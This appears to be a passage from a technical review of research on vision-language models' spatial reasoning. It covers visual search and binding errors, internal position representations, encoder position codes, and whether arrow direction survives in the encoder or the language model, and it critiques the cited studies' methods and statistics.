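Haputhanthri and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on the same 2,000 search scenes, each with 50 coloured letters and at most one target. One version answered directly, and the other pointed to the letters one by one until it found the target. The test used combinations of colour and letter that had never been targets in training, with 1 to 50 copies of the target in each scene.

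Both versions were almost perfect when there was one target. With more targets, only the pointing version stayed accurate, although extra targets should make the search easier. The direct version had probably learned a pattern in the training scenes instead of a general way to search. Pointing also shifted the model's attention from the distractors to the target.

The paper's test can't establish its conclusion that pointing eliminates binding errors. All the test scenes the paper describes contain at least one target, so a model that always answered "True" would get a perfect score. An illusory conjunction would show up as a false "True" in a scene without a target.

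In the counting experiment, the models were trained on scenes with up to 10 objects and then tested on scenes with 11 to 15. The pointing version did well, even when the objects in the new scenes were more or less varied than those in training. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on larger counts. This training included no answers above 10, so the direct version may just have learned not to give one. Pointing also helped with counting in photographs, but both versions did poorly there, even with numbers they had trained on.

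The coordinates themselves seem to matter, because performance was worse when the model wrote dots in their place or described each object before giving its location. Writing more text or listing the objects is therefore not enough to produce the full benefit. Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed similar trends.

None of these experiments tested relations between objects. Pointing should help with some relations, because a model that has written x = 20 for a dog and x = 70 for a sofa can compare the two numbers. For arrows, the model still has to trace the line, and a similar step in Ariadne, locating the nodes first, didn't help GPT-5.6. Pointing also requires training examples that give the location of every object, and Haputhanthri and colleagues note that this is unlikely to be practical for a wide range of tasks.

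### Do reasoning models still have the limit?

On simple displays, newer models have largely overcome the limit that Campbell and colleagues found. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. All the models were perfect on an easier search, where the target was the only red letter. The table gives the results for the harder search with 32 letters, where chance accuracy is 50%.

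| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 |
| o4-mini | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 |

o4-mini is a reasoning model but scored close to chance, so the ability to reason isn't enough. A model also doesn't seem to need to check each letter in writing, since Claude Opus 4.8 typically used only about five tokens per image, too few to list 32 letters. GPT-5.5 used more reasoning tokens as the number of letters grew, about five per extra letter when the target was present and three when it was absent. People do the opposite, taking longer to rule out a target than to find one, so GPT-5.5 probably doesn't check every letter before answering no.

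The weaker models' errors don't look like illusory conjunctions either. They almost never reported a red T that wasn't there, so GPT-4o scored 50% because it missed nearly every target. The models Zhang and colleagues tested made both kinds of error. In one search for a combination of colour and shape, they falsely reported the target more than half the time in the largest displays. In the hardest 3D search, they missed up to 79% of targets. Zhang and colleagues think the models fall back on a fixed answer when a display is too complex.

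Wick also removed the colour cue, so that the models had to find a black T among black Ls. Both letters consist of two strokes and differ only in how the strokes are arranged, so this is also a small test of spatial relations. Claude Opus 4.8 made no errors, and GPT-5.5 still scored 96% with 32 letters. The clearest remaining failure was on a task that did not require combining features. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to confirm that a display of vertical bars contained no tilted bar, it was right only 51 times out of 100.

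These results make interference an unlikely explanation for most of the connections that frontier models miss. GPT-5.5 can pick out one letter among 32 that share its features, but the newer GPT-5.6 gets many connections wrong in food webs with far fewer organisms. The comparison isn't exact, because finding a letter doesn't involve following a line.

### Cropping and zooming

Some models can also crop an image and zoom in on part of it while they reason. This could reduce interference by removing the other objects from view, as the separate images did for Campbell and colleagues. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B to use a crop-and-zoom tool, and tested them with and without it throughout training.

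Most of the improvement also appeared when the tool was unavailable, so the models had mainly become better at reading the original image. Training also reduced the errors that the tool caused, but it made limited progress in getting the tool to correct answers the models got wrong without it. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites other studies with similar results.

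Cropping might help more when similar objects interfere than it did in Ma and colleagues' tests, which mostly require finding small details in large images. But a crop can remove information the model needs to identify a relation. From a close-up of the dog, the model can't determine which side the sofa is on unless it also keeps track of where the crop came from. Similarly, a close-up of an arrowhead doesn't show where the arrow starts.

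## How the language model finds an object by its position

A model can write down an object's coordinates before describing it. A model that answers directly seems to do something similar internally, first working out where the object is and then using that position to retrieve the object's features. Assouel and colleagues use the term "position ID" for the internal vector that represents a position but carries no information about what is there.

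### Computing a position and then using it

Assouel and colleagues studied Qwen2-VL-7B, an older open model, by having it complete captions. For example, the image might contain a red circle and a blue square, and the caption begins "This is an image with a red circle and a". The model completes it in three steps:

1. In roughly layers 5 to 15, it matches the words "red circle" to the image and picks up the circle's position.
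2. In layers 18 to 21, it computes the position of the object that the caption hasn't mentioned yet.
3. In layers 21 to 27, it uses this position to fetch the colour and shape of that object.

To find the attention heads responsible for the second step, the researchers used another image with the two objects swapped. Suppose the blue square is on the right in the original image and on the left in the swapped one. If a head's output in the swapped run means "the missing object is on the left", copying that output into the original run should make the model retrieve the object on the left there, the red circle, and change its answer to "red". The heads with this effect were mostly in layers 18 to 21.

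For the third step, the other image had a different object, say a green star, in place of the blue square. The missing object was in the same position in both images, so copying the position would not change the answer. Only copying the output of heads that had already retrieved the object's features should change the answer to "green". These heads were mostly in layers 21 to 27, and they took information mainly from the image patches of the object being described.

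The most direct test of the index changes which tokens these heads attend to. An attention head compares a query vector, computed at the current word, with a key vector for each earlier token, and gives the most weight to the tokens whose keys match best. If the heads find objects by position, changing the position part of the keys should make them attend to the wrong object.

To isolate that part, Assouel and colleagues took the keys at two positions, such as top left and bottom right, and averaged the difference between them over many images. The objects varied from image to image, so their colours and shapes largely cancelled out. The researchers then added the difference to the keys of the top-left object and subtracted it from those of the bottom-right one. If the top-left object is a circle, its keys change roughly like this:

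circle + top left + (bottom right − top left) = circle + bottom right

The model had to complete "In this image, the color of the circle is". Swapping the keys in layers 21 to 28 made it give the colour of the other object in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of positions. The swap had much less effect in earlier layers, before the model fetches the features.

Position IDs were weaker when objects shared colours and shapes, the condition in which objects interfere with each other. On grids of nine objects, accuracy was 99% with distinct objects and 89% with similar ones. On grids of 16, it was 79% with distinct objects and 59% with similar ones. Assouel and colleagues then replaced the vector at the last word in layer 18 with an average from images of distinct objects in which the missing object was in the same place. This raised accuracy on similar objects to 94% with nine objects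 and 70% with 16, closing about half of the gap between similar and distinct objects.

They conclude that weak position IDs cause many of the binding errors. But the replacement also gives the model the correct position, which would help no matter why the model had the wrong one. Half of the gap remained even with the correct position supplied, so some errors may happen when the model fetches the features, unless later layers overwrote the position.

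### An example with three squares

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, used three coloured squares to separate position from colour. Their experiment works like this:

- The original image shows a red, a green and a blue square, from left to right. The model is asked for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. The answer is red, the first square.
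- Another image shows a brown, a grey and a black square. The model is asked for the colour of the square to the right of the grey one. The answer is black, the third square.

The researchers copied the vector at the last word of the prompt from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copied vector | Answer about the original image | What the vector supplied |
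|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Red | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 20–22 | Blue | The position of the third square |
| 23–27 | Black | The colour black |

The blue answer shows that the copied vector carried order, something like "the third one", rather than colour. The second image contains no blue square, so the vector can't have supplied that colour. If it had carried the colour of the correct square, the answer would have been black. Later layers must have used the order to look up the colour in the original image. All five models tested went through the same steps, though in different layers.

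The squares were always in the same places, so "third" and "on the right" meant the same thing. In another test, Cui, Prakash and colleagues shifted the row so that the same spot held the first square in some images and the third in others. The vectors from the vision encoder contained both the order of the squares and their absolute positions.

### Position information from the vision encoder

The language model could build these indices itself or receive the position information from the vision encoder. Cui, Prakash and colleagues argue that most of it comes from the encoder, and that the language model provides a backup.

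They first trained linear probes on the visual tokens entering the language model. The probes identified the first, second and third square almost perfectly in new images. When applied to the blank background, they also assigned most of the column around each square to that square's position, forming vertical strips.

The strips alone are weak evidence that the background patches contain information about the squares, since each background patch has its own horizontal position. In Gemma 3, the strips were present before the first attention layer, and so before any patch could receive information from the squares. In Qwen2-VL-7B, they developed over the first five to ten layers of the encoder.

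The next experiment showed that the language model uses the background tokens. Suppose the left square is red and the right square is blue, and a second image shows them the other way round. The researchers replaced the tokens of the first image's left strip with those of the second image's right strip, and the tokens of its right strip with those of the second image's left strip. The left strip still contained a red square, but its tokens now carried the position information of the right side. When the model was asked for the colour of the square to the left of the middle one, its answer changed from red to blue. Replacing only the tokens of the squares, and not the background, did not reliably change the answer.

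The information can spread beyond these strips. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral, using scenes in which two objects had traded places. Replacing all the visual tokens flipped 51% to 69% of the answers, averaged over all layers. Replacing only the tokens for the objects and their strips flipped 5% to 34%.

To test the language model without the encoder's help, Cui, Prakash and colleagues removed information about the squares' order from the visual tokens. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the centre of an image, and took the background tokens from an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60%, still above the 33% expected by chance. The language model had built its own representation of the order in layers 11 to 20, where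 replacing only the squares' tokens was now enough to change the answer. It could have used the sequence in which the visual tokens arrive.

Pixtral is an exception because its visual tokens don't seem to carry a usable order when they enter the language model, which builds one in layers 8 to 17. Pixtral was also much worse at the task, with 55% accuracy on the squares before any intervention. This fits the idea that the language model's order is a poor substitute for the encoder's.

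### Reversing the column numbers

In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the encoder's role by changing its position codes. A vision transformer attaches a position code to each image patch, because it would otherwise have almost no information about where the patch came from. The researchers left every pixel in place but assigned the codes as if the columns were numbered from right to left. With 24 columns numbered 0 to 23, a patch in column 3 received the code for column 20.

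If the position code determines left and right, reversing the codes should make the model answer as if the photograph were mirrored. With reversed codes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer as it did for the mirrored photograph on 93.2% of the left-right questions in CV-Bench. With the original codes, its answers matched those for the mirrored photograph 8.6% of the time. The agreement with reversed codes was 89.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 84.3% for InternVL3-2B.

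The language model has position numbers for the visual tokens too, but reversing them changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had been correct for both the photograph and its mirror image. For Qwen2.5-VL, this is only weak evidence that the answers don't depend on these numbers, because its language model barely distinguishes neighbouring columns by number. In InternVL3-2B, the same reversal changes the calculation much more, but the answers still hardly changed.

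The order of the codes clearly matters, but some answers flip only because rearranging the codes disrupts the model. These questions have two options, so a disrupted model will often switch to the other one. Rearranging the columns flipped 19% to 50% of the answers when the two objects stayed in order, and 60% to 74% when their order was reversed. The full mirror flipped 84% to 96%. On the What's Up photographs, which have four options, it changed 72% to 95% of the left-right answers to the opposite side.

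### Strengthening the position signal

If weak position information causes errors, strengthening it should correct some of them. Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested this on ordinary COCO photographs by adding the directions found by their position probes to the visual tokens. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the two options, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right, so chance was 25%.

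| | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the change (%) | 60 | 53 |
| Errors corrected, best strength for each question (%) | 54.5 | 40.2 |
| Errors corrected, one strength for all questions (%) | 42.6 | 26.8 |
| Errors corrected by random directions, best strength for each question (%) | 13.1 | 9.6 |

The figure of up to 55% is a best case, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the strength of the change for each question. When they chose one strength using some of the errors and tested it on others, it corrected 22% to 38% of them, while random directions corrected 0% to 19%. Each test had only 21 to 41 errors. The rates also don't account for any correct answers that the change makes wrong.

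How the method works is less clear than its name, amplification, suggests. According to the formula in the paper, the method adds the same vector to every visual token, which leaves the differences between left and right tokens unchanged. A direction trained on left and right also corrected 33% of the errors on above and below, almost as many as one trained on above and below (35%). Cui, Prakash and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared code for "first" and "second". The comparison with random directions shows that the probe directions matter, but not that the method makes positions more distinct.

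### Spatial IDs on the words of the question

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors for the words that name the objects also contain position information. When a model answers "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", the vector for the word "dog" comes to contain the dog's position in the photograph. Kang and colleagues call this part of the vector a spatial ID.

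Researchers traced an object's position through a model by running it on a photograph and its mirror image with the same question, and copying vectors between the two runs. Copying the vectors for the image tokens changed the answer when done in early layers, and copying those for all the text tokens changed it when done in later ones. Copying only the vectors for the object words changed the answer only in a narrow band of middle layers. The position therefore seems to pass from the image to the object words, then to the rest of the text.

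To extract the IDs, Kang and colleagues placed computer-generated objects at each position of a four-by-four grid, on random backgrounds, and asked questions such as "Is there a dog?" They then removed everything specific to the dog by averaging. If φ(o, p) is the vector for the word o when the object is at position p, the spatial ID of that position is:

ID(p) = average over objects of [φ(o, p) − average of φ(o, q) over all positions q]

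For example, suppose there are two positions and the vector for "dog" is (5, 1) when the dog is on the left and (5, 3) when it is on the right. The average is (5, 2), and subtracting it leaves (0, −1) for left and (0, 1) for right. If the vectors for "sofa" are (2, 4) and (2, 6), subtracting their average gives the same two results. The first entry, which distinguishes dogs from sofas, is now 0. In real models, the extracted IDs formed an approximate grid, and the vector for the word "left" was closer to the IDs from the left side.

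In a causal test on COCO photographs, Kang and colleagues added the ID of one position to the vector for the object's word and subtracted the ID of the mirrored position. Across 11 models, this reversed the preference between the correct relation and its opposite in a median of just under 65% of cases. Random vectors of the same length did so in 29.5%. It is hard to tell how large the change to the word's vector was, because the stated scaling would make each ID five times as long as that vector, but the paper also says that the step roughly preserves the vector's length.

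Spatial IDs can also help locate the source of an error. In LLaVA-1.5 and LLaMA 3.2, wrong answers tended to come with IDs that put the two objects in the wrong order, so the language model was often reasoning correctly from wrong positions. Kang and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL-2B on artificial scenes with an extra loss that rewarded correct spatial IDs. Its accuracy on COCO photographs reached 91%, compared with 85% after the same number of steps without the extra loss.

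### Encoder or language model?

The four studies agree that models represent position separately from what is at that position, but they found it in different places.

| Study | Where the position information appears | Where it originates |
|---|---|---|
| Assouel and colleagues | Last word of the prompt and keys of the image tokens | Not tested |
| Kang and colleagues | Words that name the objects | Probably the position codes of the image |
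| Cui, Prakash and colleagues | Visual tokens, including the background, then the last word | Mainly the encoder, with the language model as a backup |
| Cui, Yang and colleagues | Not traced beyond the encoder | Position code of the encoder |

Kang and colleagues describe a process inside the language model that is consistent with the encoder being the main source of position information. In their explanation, attention copies this information from the image tokens to the object words. A simple linear formula predicts most of the variation in the spatial IDs from the position codes, so the language model can build the index on the word "dog" from a position that the encoder has already supplied. Pixtral is the only model in these studies whose language model seems to construct the order by itself.

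Accounts still differ on whether, just before it answers, the model draws information directly from the image tokens or from what is already stored in the words of the question. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that models use both routes, depending on the task.

Researchers gave Qwen3-VL-4B conflicting information, with image tokens from one image and question words that carried information from another. When the model had to say how one object was positioned relative to another, its answer matched the information carried by the words in 98% of cases with simple shapes and 91% with photographs. When it had to name an object, its answer matched the image tokens in 100% of cases with simple shapes and 97% with photographs.

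Salazar and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because they asked different questions. Kang and colleagues asked how two named objects were related, while Cui, Prakash and colleagues usually asked for the colour or name of the object at a given position. The distinction isn't rigid, though, because Qwen3-VL-4B relied much more on the words when a prompt asking it to name an object also listed possible answers.

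### Is the model looking in the wrong place?

Another explanation for spatial errors is misdirected attention. Chen and colleagues argued for this in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* (2025) and proposed changing how the last token of the prompt attends to the image. The model produces its answer at that token, which usually draws little on the image tokens.

Salazar and colleagues' results suggest that this low attention isn't a fault in itself, because by the time the model answers, the words of the question already carry the information it needs from the image. When they stopped the last token from attending to the image at all, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on relations in photographs fell by only 1.5 percentage points. When they stopped the words of the question from attending to the image, it fell by 34.9 points.

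Salazar and colleagues therefore recommend working on the attention from the question to the image, or from the last token to the question. Their results don't rule out that increasing the last token's attention to the image could help. They also found that models can switch to a route they don't normally use, so strengthening the direct route from the image to the last token might supply information that the question's tokens lack.

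### Comparing positions and assigning roles

After finding both objects, the model still has to compare their positions to determine how they are related, as the spatial moment does for dual encoders. Which position it subtracts from the other depends on the question. For the same photograph, "Is the dog to the left or right of the sofa?" and "Is the sofa to the left or right of the dog?" have opposite answers. Song and colleagues call the object to be located the target and the other object the reference.

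Song and colleagues tested whether models distinguish these roles. They gave ten VLMs images or text descriptions of the same scenes, and also gave the descriptions to the language models the VLMs are built on. For each scene, they asked both versions of the question and counted how often a model got both right.

| What's Up, pairs with images (%) | Single questions right | Both questions right |
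|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 96.3 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.3 | 89.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 88.9 | 81.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 84.5 | 72.9 |

A model that makes occasional random errors will fail more pairs than single questions, so the lower scores for pairs aren't evidence of a special problem with roles. Qwen3-VL-8B got both questions right in about 89% of pairs, which is the rate expected if its errors on the two questions were independent.

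Cui, Yang and colleagues report a result with the same weakness. When Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 models made an error and the researchers then swapped the two objects in the question, the models gave the same relation again in 64% to 93% of cases. The researchers suggest that the models may have failed to bind the relation to the right objects, though they note that the models may also have located the objects badly or ignored the reference. But random errors would produce much the same pattern, because a model that is usually right will usually answer the swapped question correctly, and the correct answer is then the same relation it wrongly gave the first time.

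The pairs make it unlikely that the model stored the dog and the sofa in each other's places, because it would then get both questions wrong. We can calculate from the published scores that Qwen3-VL-8B got both wrong in only about 0.6% of pairs and exactly one right in about 10%. The visual tokens come before the question, so they are identical for both versions. Most of this model's errors must therefore arise while it processes the question, or because the position signal is too weak to outweigh a preference for one of the answers.

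Song and colleagues found position information like Kang's spatial IDs on the object words, including when the scene was given as text. Swapping the two objects' IDs changed up to 94% of the answers with images and up to 87% with text. They then looked for a separate signal for each object's role in the question, as target or reference. They compared the vectors for the same object in the two roles and averaged the difference over many objects. Because the target usually comes first in a question, this difference might have reflected only which object came first. They therefore also used wordings that put the reference first, such as "Relative to the green triangle, is the blue square on the left or right?"

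The average difference was similar for different objects, and reversing it made the models less likely to prefer the correct answer. The language model therefore seems to represent the role of each object as well as its position. Strengthening this role signal had only a small effect with images. On the What's Up photographs with left, right, on and under, the share of pairs with both answers correct rose from 70.6% to 73.9% for LLaVA-1.6, from 69.1% to 72.3% for Pixtral and from 96.1% to 96.6% for InternVL3.5. If weak role signals were the main cause of the errors, strengthening them would probably have helped more, although the added signal may have been a poor match for photographs.

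The gains were often larger with text, at up to 8.8 points, and models also had more trouble with text to begin with. Qwen3-VL-8B got both questions right for 89.2% of the pairs with images but only 63.6% with written descriptions of the same photographs. Models therefore have difficulty comparing positions and assigning roles in text as well as in images.

An object's position in a flat picture also doesn't determine its depth. In LLaVA-1.5, Kang and colleagues found that moving an object's spatial ID up or down changed the model's answers about "in front of" and "behind" as well as "above" and "below". When Cui, Yang and colleagues reversed the row codes in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder, 43.9% of its answers about which object was closer changed, compared with 19.7% when they reversed the column codes. These results fit Dan's finding that models use height in the picture as a shortcut for distance.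 Even a perfect position index can therefore lead to a wrong answer about depth.

Better use of the same visual information can improve a model's answers. Cui, Yang and colleagues examined SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B further trained on spatial tasks. When they combined SpatialLadder's language model with the original vision encoder, the whole improvement on CV-Bench's spatial questions remained. When they combined SpatialLadder's encoder with the original language model, accuracy was 4.1 points below the original model's, possibly because the two parts no longer matched.

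## Are arrows lost in the vision encoder or in the language model?

The position of an object usually reaches the language model, even when the model then gives a wrong answer. It is less clear whether the direction of an arrow does. If a diagram shows an arrow from A to B and the model reports one from B to A, the visual tokens may not have recorded which end has the arrowhead, or they may have recorded it and the language model failed to use it.

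### The case against the encoder

The first studies of this question tested vision encoders on their own. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues generated 33,750 diagrams of three nodes with varying colours, shapes, positions and arrows for *How Well Do Vision Models Encode Diagram Attributes?* (2024). They averaged the patch vectors in each layer of CLIP and BLIP and trained linear probes on the averages. The probes could read node colour, node shape and edge colour from most layers. They were worse at detecting whether two nodes were connected and which way the arrow pointed. In CLIP, the connections were easier to read from early layers than from late ones, so the encoder either lost the information or converted it to a form that is harder to extract.

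In *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?*, Terashita, Tozaki and colleagues tested whether training could fix this. They generated 100,000 diagrams with two to eight lettered nodes and drew the arrows at random so that labels and positions wouldn't predict an arrow's direction. Each caption listed the arrows in Mermaid format, such as "A --> B". They continued CLIP's contrastive training on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. Web captions rarely depend on an arrow, but these captions list only arrows, so the encoder can't match them to images well without using the connections.

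They then trained linear probes on the encoders' output, before and after this training. Chance is 50% in every column.

| Image encoder | Is the node present? (%) | Are the nodes connected? (%) | Which way does the arrow point? (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.9 | 63.9 | 51.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.9 | 72.5 | 50.9 |
| ViT-B/32, trained on diagrams | 99.4 | 72.6 | 85.7 |
| ViT-L/14, trained on diagrams | 100.0 | 73.5 | 86.0 |

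The direction scores are the clearest result. The original encoders' output contained nearly every label but almost no information about direction that the probe could use. Training raised the direction score by about 35 points.

The scores for connections are harder to interpret. The program that arranged the nodes pulls connected nodes together, so a probe can partly guess whether two nodes are connected from their distance apart. The scores after training may also be too low. Suppose one entry of the vector is 1 for an arrow from A to B, −1 for an arrow from B to A, and 0 for no arrow. A linear probe can read the direction from the sign, but it has only one cut-off for detecting a connection. If half of the pairs are connected, a cut-off of 0.5 gets all the unconnected pairs right and half of the connected ones, or 75% in total. That is close to the measured 73.5%, even though the vector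 in this example contains the complete answer. CLIP's vectors may work differently.

Terashita and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing the cues from text and position. They didn't train an encoder on diagrams that still had those cues, so the improvement may come simply from training on many arrows.

### What a trained decoder reads from the same encoder

The same study also found evidence that the original encoder keeps some information about direction. The researchers froze each encoder, attached the small language model GPT-2 and trained it to list all the arrows in a diagram. They compared the results with two complete VLMs without this training.

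| Model | Edge F1 |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-Mistral | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 50.0 |
| Original ViT-B/32 with GPT-2 | 41.3 |
| Original ViT-L/14 with GPT-2 | 66.8 |
| ViT-B/32 trained on diagrams, with GPT-2 | 51.6 |
| ViT-L/14 trained on diagrams, with GPT-2 | 96.6 |

Terashita and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is in the encoder, because training only the decoder wasn't enough. The 30-point difference between the two versions of ViT-L/14 supports this. But GPT-2's edge F1 of 66.8 with the original ViT-L/14 suggests that this encoder kept some information about direction, even though the linear probe was close to chance. A decoder that identified every connected pair and guessed each direction would get half of the arrows right, for an edge F1 of 50. It could reach 67 by listing every arrow in both directions, but the training captions never do this, so GPT-2 is unlikely to have learned it.

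LLaVA-Mistral uses the same type of encoder and scored only 11.8, so some of its errors must arise after the encoder. An unfamiliar output format probably accounts for part of the difference, though.

Probes can give conflicting results in this way because they read the encoder differently. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports experiments that keep the encoder fixed and change only the readout. One readout averages all the patches, and another uses attention to select relevant patches before combining them. Averaging can miss spatial detail that the patches contain, as with left and right in dual encoders. The same problem could affect the 2024 study, which used averaged vectors, and any conclusion about a generative VLM drawn from CLIP's pooled output.

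### The case against the language model

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, were early to argue that language models fail to use what the encoder provides. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether two circles overlapped or touched, and how many times two lines crossed. The models averaged 86.7% accuracy on the circles and 56.8% on the lines. Linear probes on the vision encoders of two small open models were at least 99.47% accurate on both tasks.

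This result doesn't carry over to arrows. Each of those images contains just two circles or two lines, so the probe only has to read one property of the whole picture, not work out which labelled nodes a line connects. The probing experiment left out the task most like reading a diagram, which was to count the coloured paths between two stations on a simple map. The four models averaged 48.9% on that task.

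*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) distinguishes perceptual failures, in which the encoder doesn't represent the information, from extraction failures, in which the encoder represents it but the language model doesn't pick it up. Its probes on the encoder could recover the correct coordinates of points in a plot even when the model reported wrong ones. But a point in a plot has a single location, as a node does, so this is also weak evidence about arrows.

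Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Nodes Are Early, Edges Are Late*, studied arrows directly. They generated diagrams of five lettered nodes and asked Qwen3-VL-8B about the nodes and the edges. Chance was 50% on both edge questions, and in the revised version of the paper, the model was right 81.2% of the time about whether A and B were connected but only 53.9% of the time about the direction of the edge.

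They also trained linear probes on single vectors inside the model, each taken from one image patch or one word of the question. In the encoder, the probes could read a node's colour and shape from patches near the node. Edge properties were much harder to read there, and became readable mainly at the question words that name A and B. The adapter made little difference, since the probes did about as well just after it as just before it.

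The scores for direction at the words of the question stayed high up to the last layer of the language model, but the model's answers were close to chance. If the scores are reliable, the direction was available in Qwen3-VL-8B, but its answers didn't reflect it.

### How high luck alone can push the probe scores

Yoshida and colleagues rate each layer by the position with the best probe score, and count a probe as successful if it beats chance. This rule is too generous, because the best of many scores is usually above chance even when every probe is only guessing.

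The direction test has 200 images for each arrangement of the nodes, 100 for each direction. A probe that guesses will score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 points. If 256 patches each provided an independent guess, the best of them would score about 60% on average. The researchers average these best scores over several arrangements, but this doesn't remove the upward bias, because each score is already a maximum.

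The 256 patches might amount to only 10 or 50 independent guesses, because neighbouring patches have similar vectors and a single probe classifies all the patches in a layer.

The probe can also answer "absent". The researchers added this third option because their first probes took shortcuts, such as reporting the colour of whatever patch they received without identifying node A. Half of the training diagrams therefore lack the edge in question, but every test diagram contains it, so "absent" is always wrong in the test. A probe that answers "absent" for 10% of the test images and guesses the direction for the rest will average 45% accuracy.

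The table gives the expected best score when the probe knows nothing about direction.

| Independent guesses | Never answers "absent" (%) | "Absent" for 10% of images (%) | "Absent" for 30% of images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| 10 | 55.4 | 50.4 | 40.2 |
| 50 | 58.0 | 52.9 | 42.6 |
| 256 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 44.5 |

Luck could therefore produce a best score in the mid-50s, and up to about 60% in the extreme case, but only if the probe almost always recognises that A and B are connected. A probe that had learned nothing would always answer "absent", the most common label in training, and score 0%. A score just above 50% is thus some evidence that the vector records the connection, but none that it records the direction. A score of 70% would be hard to explain by luck.

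In the first version of the paper, the probes for direction scored above 50% at only 0.6% of the encoder's patch positions, compared with 19.1% for node colour. In a grid of 256 patches, 0.6% is only one or two, which could easily be luck. The scores at the question's words are more convincing because they are high at the words that name the nodes, where one would expect to find the information.

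Training probes on shuffled labels would directly measure how much luck contributes to the score. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrained each probe 1,000 times this way. For the arrow experiment, one would also have to pick the best position again after each shuffle, so that the baseline benefits from that choice as the real score does.

The results also depend on the kind of diagram. When Yoshida and colleagues repeated the experiment on edited flowcharts, probes on the vision encoder already beat chance for every edge property. But the test for direction used variations of a single flowchart, always with the same two boxes, so it can't show that the direction result holds for flowcharts in general.

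### A causal test that can't settle the question

Yoshida and colleagues also checked whether the model uses the patches that the probes single out. They replaced all the patches with above-chance probe scores by an average of the other patches, then asked the questions again. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen patches. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B in the first version of the paper:

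| Question | Before (%) | Selected patches replaced (%) | Random patches replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of node A | 91.4 | 11.7 | 83.4 |
| Colour of the edge between A and B | 57.3 | 32.1 | 53.8 |
| Are A and B connected? | 69.6 | 69.4 | 68.6 |
| Direction of the edge | 49.3 | 48.8 | 50.3 |

The model clearly uses the selected patches to name the colour of a node. The test can't show anything about arrow direction, because the answers about direction were already at chance and removing information couldn't make them worse.

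The revised version acknowledges this, but gives the same explanation for the question of whether two nodes are connected. The explanation doesn't work there because Qwen3-VL-8B answered that question well above chance, so its accuracy could have fallen. It didn't fall, perhaps because the probes identified the wrong patches or because the model had the same information elsewhere.

### Training the language model alone

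The best evidence that the visual tokens contain an arrow's direction comes from training rather than from probes. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 4,900 diagrams, once adjusting only the language model and once adjusting the encoder as well.

| Question | Before training (%) | Language model trained (%) | Encoder and language model trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of node A | 95.5 | 99.0 | 93.5 |
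| Colour of the edge between A and B | 80.6 | 90.6 | 91.6 |
| Are A and B connected? | 81.2 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| Direction of the edge | 53.9 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| Is there a path from A to B? | 55.9 | 59.1 | 68.0 |

Accuracy on direction rose by 17 points with no change to the encoder, so the visual tokens must already have contained some information about direction. Luck is a poor explanation because nobody picked the best of many positions, and even on 200 questions, an accuracy of 70.8% would be almost six standard deviations above chance.

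Only 200 of the 4,900 training diagrams had a question about direction. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that the language model learned to use information it already received. Training the encoder as well added two points on the direction question and nine on the path question, which can require following several arrows in a row.

Some of the gain may come simply from learning what the answer options mean. The model was asked "What is the direction of the edge between node A and node B?" and given the options "forward" and "backward", but the question doesn't define "forward" as from A to B. A model that saw the arrowhead perfectly could take "forward" to mean from left to right, and in randomly arranged diagrams it would then be correct about half the time. The probes learn the meaning of the labels from examples, and the fine-tuned model could learn it in the same way. The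 gap between the probes and the model's answers could therefore be partly because the model interprets "forward" differently from people.

The result from Geetha and colleagues makes this more plausible. Qwen3-VL-4B, a smaller model from the same family, scored 92.1% when they asked where the arrow between two named shapes pointed. But wording is unlikely to explain everything, because Qwen3-VL-8B still got 29% of the directions wrong after seeing 200 examples of what "forward" meant in training. The diagrams may also be harder to read than those of Geetha and colleagues, or the training may have been too short.

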